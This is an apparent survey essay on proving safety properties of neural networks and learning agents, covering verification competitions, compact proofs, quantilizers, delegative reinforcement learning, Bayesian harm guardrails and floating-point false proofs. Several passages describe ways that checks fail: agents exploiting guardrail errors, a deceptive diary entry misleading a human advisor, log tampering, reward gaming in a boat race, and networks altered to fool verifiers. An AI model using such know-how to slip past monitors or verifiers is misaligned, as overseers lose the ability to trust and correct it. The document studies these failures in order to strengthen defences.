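| ACAS Xu | Limits on the advisory in a given region | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 139 |
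| Aircraft component wear | Estimate of remaining life is stable, monotonic or within a range | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 | 45 |
| Image generators | Generated picture shows an obstacle at about the requested distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 8 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | Small changes to the image don't change the class | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 | 25 |
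| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | Small changes to the image don't change the class | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 127 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The largest image generators have many times more parameters than the CIFAR-100 classifiers, but only five of their inputs vary: one for the distance and four for the surroundings. The verifier can therefore cut the input region into small boxes. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. The verification questions about it range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 pixel values.

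Splitting accounts for much of what the tools can do. Kaulen entered a deliberately minimal verifier, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. On the CORA classifiers, however, it solved 147 questions, only five fewer than the winner, mostly because these networks have counterexamples that are easy to find.

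The 94% figure is a poor guide to how often a verifier would succeed on a network that somebody wanted to use. Nearly a third of the questions concern text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units. The entrants also propose many of the benchmarks, vote on which ones count and tune their tools for them. However, the team that proposed the CIFAR-100 questions made that set harder by removing those that a basic method could already prove. A harder set of 60 questions, also from Kaulen, includes 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds each. On this set, α,β-CROWN solved 38, and the tools in third and fourth place solved 20 and 16.

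The networks in Kaulen's set had already undergone certified training, which rewards a network for having tight bounds. This makes proofs easier but lowers accuracy. One of his classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network gives the right class and keeps it when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255. When Kaulen trained the same design for changes of up to 8/255, the two figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Most of this lost accuracy comes from making the network robust in a way that a verifier can confirm, so a designer has to decide whether the proof is worth the loss.

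### What people have proved about transformers

Language models are transformers, networks whose attention layers control how much each position in the input contributes to every other position. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound products and exponentials as well as ReLUs. The two transformers in VNN-COMP's vision benchmark have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers limited them to two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The property to be verified is that a change of 1/255 in the pixel values doesn't alter the class.

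In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) shortened proofs about trained networks by using explanations from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network carries out. They trained small transformers with one attention layer to output the largest of several numbers, for instance four numbers from 0 to 63. Their specification was a lower bound on accuracy, the share of all possible inputs on which the network is right. Each proof combined a program that calculated such a bound from the weights with an argument that the bound could never exceed the network's true accuracy. They wrote 102 of these programs and tried them on networks from 151 training runs.

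The most direct proof is to run the network on every input. With four numbers there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, and the bound is exact. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The other numbers do harm only by drawing attention away, and they do the most when they all have the worst value. With some allowance for their positions, the program then needs to consider only 64³ combinations, about 262,000, of three values: the largest number, the last number and one distracting number. This bound is looser because the program assumes a worst case that most inputs do not come near.

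Even shorter proofs replace the weight matrices with simpler ones that capture the algorithm and treat the rest as error. Gross and colleagues consider these errors the main obstacle because they have no structure that can be described briefly. The errors largely cancel when the network runs, but a proof that doesn't examine them individually must assume that they all add up in the harmful direction, and these overestimates compound over several steps. Among the researchers' proofs, shorter ones required more understanding of the network, and for a given length, a more faithful explanation gave a tighter bound.

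Later work applied the idea to other small networks. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip et al., 2024) studied one-layer transformers trained to add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock, and aimed to bound the ReLU layer in time proportional to its number of parameters. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu et al., 2025) studied networks with one hidden layer, trained to combine permutations of five objects. Its proof ran three times faster than trying all 14,400 inputs and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. A threefold speedup on so small a problem is modest as verification, but a compact proof can also test an explanation of a network, because an explanation that leaves out something important will produce a poor bound. Explanations from earlier papers, turned into proofs in the same way, gave no useful bound.

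### The distance to frontier language models

Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*. A model with 200 billion would have about 1,400 times as many as VGGNet16 and more than 2.6 million times as many as the larger of the competition's vision transformers. The gap in possible inputs is even larger. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms, compared with 16.8 million inputs for the network that finds the largest of four numbers. Even a proof whose length grew only with the cube of the vocabulary would have to cover 10¹⁵ combinations, before accounting for any further layers.

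Even with faster tools, researchers would still have to decide what to prove, and Dolcetti and colleagues point out that properties of generated text are harder to define than properties of a class label. VNN-COMP's text benchmark avoids this difficulty by checking a classifier of users' sentences instead of generated text. Its two tasks are recognising when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human and recognising risky questions to a medical chatbot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters then labels. For each test sentence, the designers generated rewordings, calculated their lists of numbers and drew the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier proves that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

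The proof therefore leaves out the language model, which does most of the computation. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, and it may miss rewordings that nobody generated. Such a filter can still be useful in front of a larger system, and proving properties of it is feasible today. But the proof shows only that the classifier treats these points alike, not that the chatbot recognises the question however the user phrases it.

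### Who checks the verifier?

A verifier is a program of many thousands of lines and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded 955 wrong answers from one tool, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from a third tool and one from the winner. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, which do not lead anyone to trust an unsafe network. The tool with 955 wrong answers had a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, recorded only 5 wrong answers from NeuralSAT, although both years' reports list the same version of its code. The difference must come largely from the larger set of questions and the new rules for checking answers in 2026, so a low error count may only mean that the questions did not expose the errors.

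False proofs are the dangerous errors and the hardest to detect. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they reject a claimed proof only when another tool supplies a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds and may then report that a property holds, a method its author calls unsound. On the 21 questions about image generators, the organisers credited it with nine proved properties, one more than either of the two leading tools. It lost the round because of two wrong answers, but nobody could refute the ninth "proof", which may or may not be correct.

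Researchers have therefore built test problems with known answers. Examples include Manino's puzzles and SoundnessBench, which contains planted counterexamples that the usual search methods have trouble finding. In the 2025 edition, every property in SoundnessBench was false, so any claimed proof indicated a bug. Agreement between tools is weaker evidence of a correct result because the tools share code and ideas. SuperSimple, for example, uses the α,β-CROWN team's library for linear bounds.

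Some errors come from the general-purpose solvers that complete verifiers rely on. Szász and colleagues note that these solvers may use shortcuts that break soundness. They cite Dániel Zombori and colleagues (2021), who exploited numerical errors in such a solver to mislead a verifier. Someone who wants an unsafe network approved could exploit such errors too, and testing the verifier on ordinary networks would not reveal them.

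A better remedy is to make the verifier produce a certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check. For the first region in the worked example, the certificate consists of two multipliers, 1 for the constraint *x*₁ ≥ 0.4 and 3 for the constraint *x*₂ ≤ 0.3. Combining the constraints with these multipliers gives *x*₁ − 3*x*₂ ≥ −0.5, so *y* ≥ 0. The checker only has to multiply and add, regardless of how the verifier found the multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints rules out a violation. If the verifier splits the problem, the certificate is a tree of cases with multipliers for each final case, and the checker also confirms that the cases cover every input.

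Omri Isac and colleagues added certificates of this kind to an existing verifier in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). On the ACAS Xu networks, the verifier could produce them in almost all cases with little extra computation. But a proof with millions of cases needs a certificate with millions of entries. VNN-COMP still doesn't require certificates, though its organisers named them as a long-term goal in both 2025 and 2026. The 1,982 properties that α,β-CROWN reported as true in 2026 therefore rest on trust in its code and on the other tools' failure to refute them.

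The need for proof certificates has grown now that AI writes verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and the tool came second in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 questions, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. That is encouraging, but a test that finds no errors does not prove there are none. If every proof came with a certificate, users would not need to care whether a person or an AI wrote the search program.

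James Tobler and colleagues proved the verifier itself correct in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, presented at the 2025 Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV). Their program is simple enough for such a proof because it uses a single number, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast an output can change as the input moves. In the worked example, the first layer can stretch a distance by at most √2 and the second by at most √5, and a ReLU never stretches one, so √10, about 3.162, is a valid constant. At the centre of the first region, where *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.2, the output is 0.4. Every point in the region is within about 0.141 of the centre, so *y* is at least 0.4 − 3.162 × 0.141, or about −0.05. This proves *y* > −0.1 without any reasoning about individual units.

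For a classifier, the program applies the same test to the gap between the winning score and each of the others. If every gap at the given input exceeds the Lipschitz constant times ε, no change smaller than ε can alter the class. The check takes milliseconds, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) mentions recent work that applies it to models with a billion parameters. But the constant is a product with one factor for each layer. If each of 50 layers could double a distance, the constant would be about 10¹⁵, too large for the certificate to be useful, so designers have to train networks to keep it small. The method also proves only robustness, not properties like the one about an aircraft straight ahead.

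Even a program this small can contain errors. Power iteration, a common way to calculate how far a layer can stretch a distance, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the constant is too small and the certificate may be false. Tobler and colleagues used a method that approaches the value from above, did the calculation with exact fractions, and proved in Dafny that the program meets its specification. The result is sound for the theoretical network but does not cover the deployed network, for which Murray found false certificates.

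Murray's own certifier allows for rounding, but it issues certificates through a separate Python program that nobody has verified. He proved the underlying theory in Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean. AI did much of the work on both the theory and the program. Because Rocq had checked the proofs, Murray could limit his audit of the theory to the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. He had to validate the Python program by other means.

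*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) brings these parts together in Lean. It defines neural networks and includes interval and linear bounds, along with a checker for certificates. The same definition is used to run a network and to prove things about it, which removes one way for the network that runs to differ from the one in the proof. An outside tool can do the computationally heavy search on graphics processors and pass its result to the checker. If the checker is proved correct, the outside tool does not need to be trusted, but Lean's kernel and the software and hardware that run the checker still do.

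## Proving a bound for an agent that learns

A proof of a network's input-output property no longer applies once the network is retrained, and an agent that keeps learning in use changes its weights with every update. Engineers could run the verifier after every update and reject the updates that fail, but that would not show that the agent ever learns its task. They could instead prove something about the learning algorithm, which stays the same while the weights change. Many theorems of this kind are bounds on regret.

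A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and regret is the expected total reward of the best policy for the environment minus the agent's expected total reward. Theorists usually want regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. For instance, if regret is at most √*T* after *T* rounds, the agent has lost at most 100 points after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the bound on its average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

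As the example of the learning turn adviser showed, a regret bound may still allow a collision. It protects against a disaster only if the disaster would destroy more value than the bound permits. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, writes regret as a sum of nonnegative losses from individual actions, so good decisions elsewhere cannot cancel a bad one. If an agent's regret is at most 1% of the achievable value, and a certain mistake would destroy at least half of that value, then the agent makes this mistake with probability at most 2%.

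The guarantee also depends on the reward being right. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) cites an agent in a boat-racing game that learned it could score more by circling and hitting the same boost than by finishing the race. The agent did very well by that score, so a bound on its regret would not have revealed the problem.

### Two buttons

Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons on a panel, A or B, in every round. In environment 1, each press of A earns one point, but pressing B even once permanently stops the agent from earning points. In environment 2, the buttons are swapped. Nothing on the panel shows which environment the agent is in.

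Let *p* be the probability that the agent presses A first. Since it has seen nothing yet, *p* is the same in both environments. Over *T* rounds, its expected regret is at least (1 − *p*)*T* in environment 1 and at least *pT* in environment 2. These lower bounds add up to *T*, so the expected regret is at least *T*/2 in at least one environment. This is true for any algorithm, however much computing power it has. No bound that grows more slowly than *T* can hold for a class that includes both environments, so none can hold for all environments.

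The state after the wrong press is a trap. Most regret bounds in the literature avoid traps by assumption. Some theorists assume that the agent can always reach any state from any other, although, as *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes, jumping off a cliff is often irreversible. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or stop counting the losses from a trap once the agent enters it. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such bounds for broad classes of environments enter every trap they encounter because they explore at random, which is harmless in a simulator but not in surgery. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), for example, one agent wanders until it has visited every state at least once, and only then begins to choose cautiously.

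An agent in a world with traps therefore needs some knowledge that it did not get by trial and error. The argument above requires only one trap, so it does not depend on how common traps are. In the theorems below, this knowledge comes from a record of ordinary behaviour, a human advisor, or a prior (the probabilities assigned to theories before any data come in).

### Quantilizers: staying close to ordinary behaviour

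In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It needs a score for ranking actions and a base policy *D*, which might be the actions that competent people take, each with its probability. An ordinary optimizer takes the action with the highest score. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by score and draws one at random from the best fraction *q*. With *q* = 1 it copies the base policy, and as *q* shrinks it acts more like an optimizer.

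The proof of its safety bound takes a few lines. Let *Q*(*a*) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*. For an action below the cut-off, *Q*(*a*) = 0. For an action above it, *Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q*, because the agent keeps the relative probabilities and scales them up until they sum to one. An action exactly at the cut-off receives whatever probability is left, which is at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. So *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action. Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost that is never negative. Then

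Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*),

which means that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the base policy. The designers do not need to know which actions are costly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that quantilizing is the optimal strategy among those with this limit on cost.

To apply the bound to disasters, let the cost be 1 for a disastrous action and 0 for any other. If people following the base policy cause a disaster once in ten million decisions, and *q* is one in a thousand, the quantilizer causes one with probability at most 10⁻⁷/10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴. For example, suppose the base policy is equally likely to choose any of ten million actions, one of them disastrous. The best thousandth contains 10,000 actions. If the disastrous action is among them, the quantilizer picks it one time in 10,000, while an optimizer would pick it every time if it had the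 highest score.

Any error in the base rate changes the bound by the same factor. If people really cause a disaster once in 100,000 decisions, the bound rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². If the rate is higher than one in a thousand, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. The assumed rate may be wrong because the agent works in conditions that the people never faced, or because the actual base policy is a network trained to imitate people. Such a network would have to match them even on actions they take once in ten million decisions, and its training data contain hardly any of those.

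The bound depends on costs never being negative. Suppose a base policy chooses equally often between an action that does 100 units of harm and one that does 100 units of good, with neither effect counted in the score. Its average cost is zero, but a quantilizer with *q* = ½ may always take the harmful action, at a cost of 100. Carey proved that if the effects missing from the score can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the base policy keeps any guarantee.

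Ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI's summary. Each choice can make an action up to 1/*q* times more likely, so a harmful sequence of two choices can become up to 1/*q*² times more likely. With *q* = 10⁻³, a sequence that people produce once in ten million times could occur one time in ten. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long series of decisions and gives a fast algorithm, but it assumes that the costs of separate rounds are independent. That assumption fails for a plan whose steps are harmless individually but dangerous together.

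Best-of-*N* sampling, a common way of running language models, is close to quantilization. The model produces *N* answers and a scoring program picks one. The chance that a given harmful answer appears among the *N* is at most *N* times its chance in a single sample, so *N* corresponds to 1/*q*. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calculates, in a simplified model where answer quality follows a normal distribution, that even a perfect choice among *N* answers is on average at most √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations better than a typical answer. This limit is about 3.7 for a thousand answers and 5.3 for a million. Going from a thousand answers to a million therefore adds at most about two standard deviations of quality, but multiplies the risk bound by a thousand.

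Carey tried quantilizers on three simple games with misleading scores. In one, a car had to get out of a valley, but its score rewarded distance to the right. The base policies came from 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded human games. In all three, an agent trained to maximize the score did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. However, they clearly outperformed plain imitation in only one game, with *q* = 0.01, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that game. In the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

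### Delegating to a human advisor

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning lets the agent ask for help. In each round the agent either acts or delegates. When it delegates, a human advisor takes one of the same actions that the agent could have taken, and the agent sees which one it was and what state followed. The theorem makes two assumptions about the advisor, which must hold in every state:

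- The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value. The probability of such an action has to be exactly zero.
- The advisor takes an action that is optimal in the long term with a probability greater than some number *ε*, which may be small.

Kosoy calls such an advisor *ε*-sane. The proof also assumes that the agent starts with *N* hypotheses, each describing both how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. One of these hypotheses must be true, and the advisor must be *ε*-sane under all of them. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, and the agent must know the reward of each state.

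An advisor of this kind solves the two-button problem. If there is also a third button that only lets a round pass, an advisor with *ε* = 0.05 may press it most of the time, provided that it presses the good button more than once in 20 rounds on average. The agent delegates until it sees the advisor press A or B, which takes fewer than 20 rounds on average. If the advisor presses A, the agent can discard the hypothesis that A is the trap, because the advisor never presses the trap.

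The general algorithm works the same way. At the start of each interval, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and looks up the best action under it. It then checks whether the advisor might take this action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe by the first assumption, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. After each round, the agent updates its beliefs and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold *η*. Each delegation is expected to yield at least a minimum amount of information about which hypothesis is true. The agent lacks only a limited amount of this information at the start, so the number of delegations is also limited.

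The resulting bound on regret, as a share of the largest possible reward, is

regret < *C* · [*N*⁶ · ln *N* · (1/*ε* + *k*) · (*t* + 1)]^¼ · (1 − *γ*)^¼.

Here *k* is the number of actions, *t* measures how bad a non-fatal mistake can be, and *C* is a constant the theorem does not specify. The discount *γ* is the weight of each round relative to the one before, so 1/(1 − *γ*) is roughly the number of rounds that matter. If that number grows by a factor of 10,000, the bound on regret falls by a factor of 10 and the number of delegations rises by about the same factor. If the advisor is ten times less likely to act optimally, the bound on regret rises by at most 78%. The number of hypotheses, *N*, matters much more, because doubling it nearly triples the bound.

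The bound is far too loose to certify an actual agent. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions, *ε* = 0.01, *t* = 10 and *C* = 1, the theorem guarantees regret below 1% only if about 6 × 10²³ rounds matter. At one round per second, that many rounds would take more than a million times the age of the universe. The agent may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not prove that it will. It does prove that an agent can learn in a world with traps if it has a suitable advisor. Even then, there is a small risk, with a probability of at most *η*(*N* − 1), that the agent drops the true hypothesis by accident, and after that nothing keeps it out of traps.

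The first assumption about the advisor is the hardest to accept, because people do make irreversible mistakes and no amount of observation can show that a probability is exactly zero. A less obvious objection is that a person may act sanely alone but not in the middle of a plan that an AI has made. For example, an agent might half build a nuclear reactor and then hand the controls to someone who does not know how reactors work. The theorem requires the advisor to be sane in that state as well. The problem would remain even if the agent copied the advisor's behaviour perfectly, because the reasons for its actions would be inside the agent, where the real advisor could not read them and continue the plan.

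Kosoy accepted that this was a real problem and suggested a diary. The advisor writes down the reasoning behind each action, and the diary counts as part of the environment. The agent learns that the advisor would not build a reactor without an explanation in the diary, so it does not build one without an explanation either. Critics replied that this amounts to requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy answered that transparency would follow from the protocol and some mild assumptions, without a separate technique. But she had no theorem for the diary, and one of her assumptions was that writing in it has no side effects on the world. That is doubtful when the agent writes the entries. A false but convincing entry could lead the advisor into a trap, and then the first assumption fails.

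The assumption that one of the hypotheses is true is also strong. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains that an agent can only use hypotheses it has the computing power to simulate, and it cannot simulate the real world. The world may even contain other agents trying to simulate this one. Kosoy's proposed remedy, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, so it can predict some things and leave others open.

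### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) puts the learning into a guardrail, a program that estimates the harm a proposed action might do and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The agent itself can be of any kind. The guardrail maintains a list of theories about the world and calculates the posterior probability of each, meaning its probability given the evidence so far. One of the theories is assumed to be right, but the guardrail has no certain way to tell which. If it follows the majority of theories, it may go against the right one. If it uses the most pessimistic forecast from any theory, it will never underestimate the risk, but it will hardly ever approve an action. The paper's theorems show which theories the guardrail can safely ignore.

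The proof starts from the fact that, when the true theory generates the data, 1 divided by its posterior probability does not rise on average. The chance that such a quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/*δ* is at most *δ*. So with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the posterior of the true theory never drops below *δ* times its prior. For example, if the prior is 0.2 and *δ* is 5%, the posterior stays above 0.01 forever with at least 95% probability.

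The guardrail can therefore drop very improbable theories. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least *α* times the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones. If *α* is below *δ* times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true theory is always on the list. The true probability of harm is then at most the highest probability that any theory on the list gives. Here is an invented case with *α* = 0.009:

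| Theory | Posterior | Probability that the action does harm | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.850 | 0.001 | Yes |
| B | 0.130 | 0.01 | Yes |
| C | 0.015 | 0.3 | Yes |
| D | 0.005 | 0.9 | No |

The bound is 0.3, from theory C. The average over all four theories, weighted by their posteriors, is about 0.011. A guardrail that blocks anything above 0.05 would forbid the action if it used the bound but allow it if it used the average.

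The theorem covers every action at every time with the same *δ* and allows the data to depend on the agent's earlier actions, but it only limits the risk of one action. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions, each with a 10% risk, lead to harm with a probability of about 93%. They also prove that, for independent observations from a fixed source, the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability never underestimates the risk after enough data. But this second result does not specify how much data is enough, and an agent that learns as it acts does not produce independent observations.

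The guardrails were tested on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward goes over a limit. The agent played up to 25 rounds per game and started with 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts, so a guarantee with *δ* = 5% needs *α* below about 0.00005. With *α* near zero, as any useful guarantee required here, the guardrail refused almost every action, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little reward. With *α* near 1, the guardrail refused few actions and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

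The guarantee depends on the prior of the true theory, which nobody can measure. Many theorists use priors that halve with each extra bit needed to write a theory down. A true theory of only 100 bits then has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. At *δ* = 1%, *α* would have to be below 10⁻³², and the list of theories to check would be enormous. If the true theory is missing from the list of candidates, its prior is zero and the theorem does not apply. The theorem also assumes exact posteriors, but in practice a neural network would have to estimate them. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit the network's errors.

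Records of harm can also be false. As long as the log is accurate, no amount of data can distinguish the theory "this happens when harm occurs" from the theory "this happens when the log shows harm". After the first false entry, the evidence favours the second theory, which is wrong. A small *α* offers some protection, because the guardrail will probably still have both theories on its list before that first failure. If the correct theory counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

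Bengio now works on these ideas at LawZero, a research organisation in Montréal, under the name Scientist AI. The system is meant to explain the world by Bayesian inference without having goals or taking actions, and one intended use is to monitor AI agents. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that even a stronger system may miss some dangerous outputs, and that if the guardrail is as capable as the agent, there is little reason to use the untrusted agent. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that for any non-trivial class of dangerous programs, no guardrail can block every program in the class and nothing else. This result does not contradict the harm bound, since a guardrail that uses the bound will also block many harmless actions. The 2025 paper's argument is more serious, because it concerns filters with limited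 computing power and the harm bound assumes unlimited computing power.

### What someone would have to measure

Taylor, Kosoy, and Bengio and colleagues proved their theorems about idealised agents, not deployed frontier systems. Some recent work is closer to practice but proves less. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) analyses a guardian model that advises a language model to refuse harmful requests, whereas other guardians block them outright. If software forces the language model to follow the advice, the combination is exactly as safe as outright blocking. Otherwise, the extra risk is at most the rate at which the language model ignores the advice, which engineers can estimate from samples. The theorem does not limit the harm from requests the guardian misses, and it does not cover a model that keeps learning.

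The table shows what each theorem takes for granted and which number has to come from outside the proof.

| Theorem | Main assumptions | Parameter to be measured |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer: expected cost at most 1/*q* times the base policy's | Costs are never negative; the agent samples exactly from the best fraction *q*; a single decision | The base policy's rate of disasters |
| Delegative reinforcement learning: regret falls as more rounds matter | One of *N* hypotheses is true; the reward is right; the advisor never enters a trap | The advisor's chance *ε* of acting optimally, and the rate of fatal errors, which must be zero |
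| Harm bound for independent data | The true theory has a prior above zero; the source of the data never changes | The amount of data that is enough |
| Harm bound for any data | *α* is below *δ* times the true theory's prior; posteriors are exact | A lower limit on the true theory's prior |
| Guardian as advisor: little or no extra risk compared with outright blocking | The guardian's own errors are acceptable | How often the model ignores advice to refuse |

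## From real numbers to computer arithmetic

The proofs about trained networks treated every weight, input and score as a real number with as many digits as it needs. A processor keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after nearly every operation. The rounding errors are usually tiny, but a proof covers every input in a region, including those for which a tiny error changes the answer. The proof does not apply to the running program until someone has accounted for these errors.

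### How a computer rounds

Floating point is scientific notation with a limited number of digits. With three decimal digits, a computer would store 4,560 as 4.56 × 10³ and 7.89 as 7.89 × 10⁰. Their exact sum is 4,567.89, which the computer would round to 4.57 × 10³. Processors do the same in binary. The float64 format keeps 53 binary digits and float32 keeps 24. The float16 and bfloat16 formats keep only 11 and 8, but they save memory and time, which matters for large networks.

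Above 2⁵³, float64 can represent only even numbers. The number 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the usual rule rounds it to 2⁵³. A program working from left to right therefore gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. The IEEE 754 floating-point standard specifies how to round each operation, but whoever writes the program or the library it uses chooses the order of operations.

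Neural networks consist mostly of long sums. There are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers, even if *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* count as one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports 102 different results from adding the same eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders.

Rounding can also make a program violate a property that its formula satisfies. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, which is commonly used in place of sigmoids, S-shaped functions that take more computation. SoftSign turns *x* into *x*/(|*x*| + 1), which always rises as *x* rises. In float32, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. A proof that the formula never gives a smaller output for a larger input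 would therefore be correct but would not apply to the program.

### Soundness for the theoretical and the deployed network

A verifier is sound for the theoretical network if every property it reports as true holds when the network's formulas are computed exactly. It is sound for the deployed network if every such property holds for any result the program may compute on its machine, in any order of operations it may use.

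Murray points out that rounding occurs both when the network runs and when the verifier does its calculations. A well-known remedy for the verifier's rounding is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact value stays between them. Tobler's verified certifier uses exact fractions instead. Neither method deals with rounding in the network itself.

Many verifiers don't account for floating-point arithmetic, either in the network or in their own calculations. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of the field, found only a few papers that did. Murray's more recent review lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA among the tools that assume real arithmetic in both places. The properties that α,β-CROWN proved in the 2026 competition therefore apply to theoretical networks that compute in real arithmetic.

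### False proofs

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the gap between real-number and floating-point arithmetic produces false proofs. They checked the results of MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on image classifiers against five PyTorch implementations of the networks' main operation, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. For each implementation, they found images that MIPVerify had certified as keeping their class under any change up to a set size. They also found changes within that limit that made the program assign a different class. The implementations round differently, so each needed its own search.

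Their explanation relies on continuity. Each image has a margin, which is the smallest lead that the correct class has over the other classes after any permitted change. The margin is positive for an image that the network classifies robustly and negative for one that it misclassifies. If the first image gradually turns into the second, the margin must pass through zero, and just before that it is positive but arbitrarily small. A complete verifier proves every true property of the theoretical network, so it must prove robustness there too, although rounding error can easily exceed such a small margin. It will therefore prove some properties that the deployed network may violate.

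Szász and colleagues proved that even verifiers that round their bounds outwards can have this problem. Their interval bounds always contain the exact output, but can exclude the output that the deployed network computes. For example, an interval verifier that evaluates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right gets [0, 0] after the subtraction and [1, 1] after the addition, correctly proving that the exact result is 1. If the deployed program instead computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, it gets 0, which is outside the interval.

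A verifier that followed the deployed order would have rounded 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ for the lower bound and up to 2⁵³ + 2 for the upper bound, and finished with [0, 2], which contains both results. In general, interval bounds contain the deployed output if the verifier repeats the program's operations in the same order and with the same precision, because each rounded result then lies between the two rounded bounds. If the order is unknown, the verifier has to cover every order the machine might use. Szász and colleagues argue that such problems make it computationally much harder to guarantee soundness for the deployed network.

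They then tested well-known verifiers on networks they had deliberately altered. The networks recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images, and the alterations made their behaviour depend on details such as the order or precision of the arithmetic. One altered network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in one setting but only 0.11% in another. Every verifier missed at least two of the alterations. A buyer could therefore get good test results in the first setting and a claimed proof from one of these verifiers, yet have a network that fails almost completely when deployed in the second setting.

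This experiment does not show that ordinary training produces such networks. Murray tested both ordinary and deliberately altered networks with Tobler's certifier, which seemed unlikely to issue false certificates because it overestimates how strongly a network reacts to changes and so leaves some slack. On three ordinary image classifiers, he found 30 false certificates per network, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual sizes, such as 0.3 for the MNIST network, his search found no false certificate for any test image. When he altered the weights to provoke rounding errors, the MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but 24 of those certificates were false. For two networks that classify harder images, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false.

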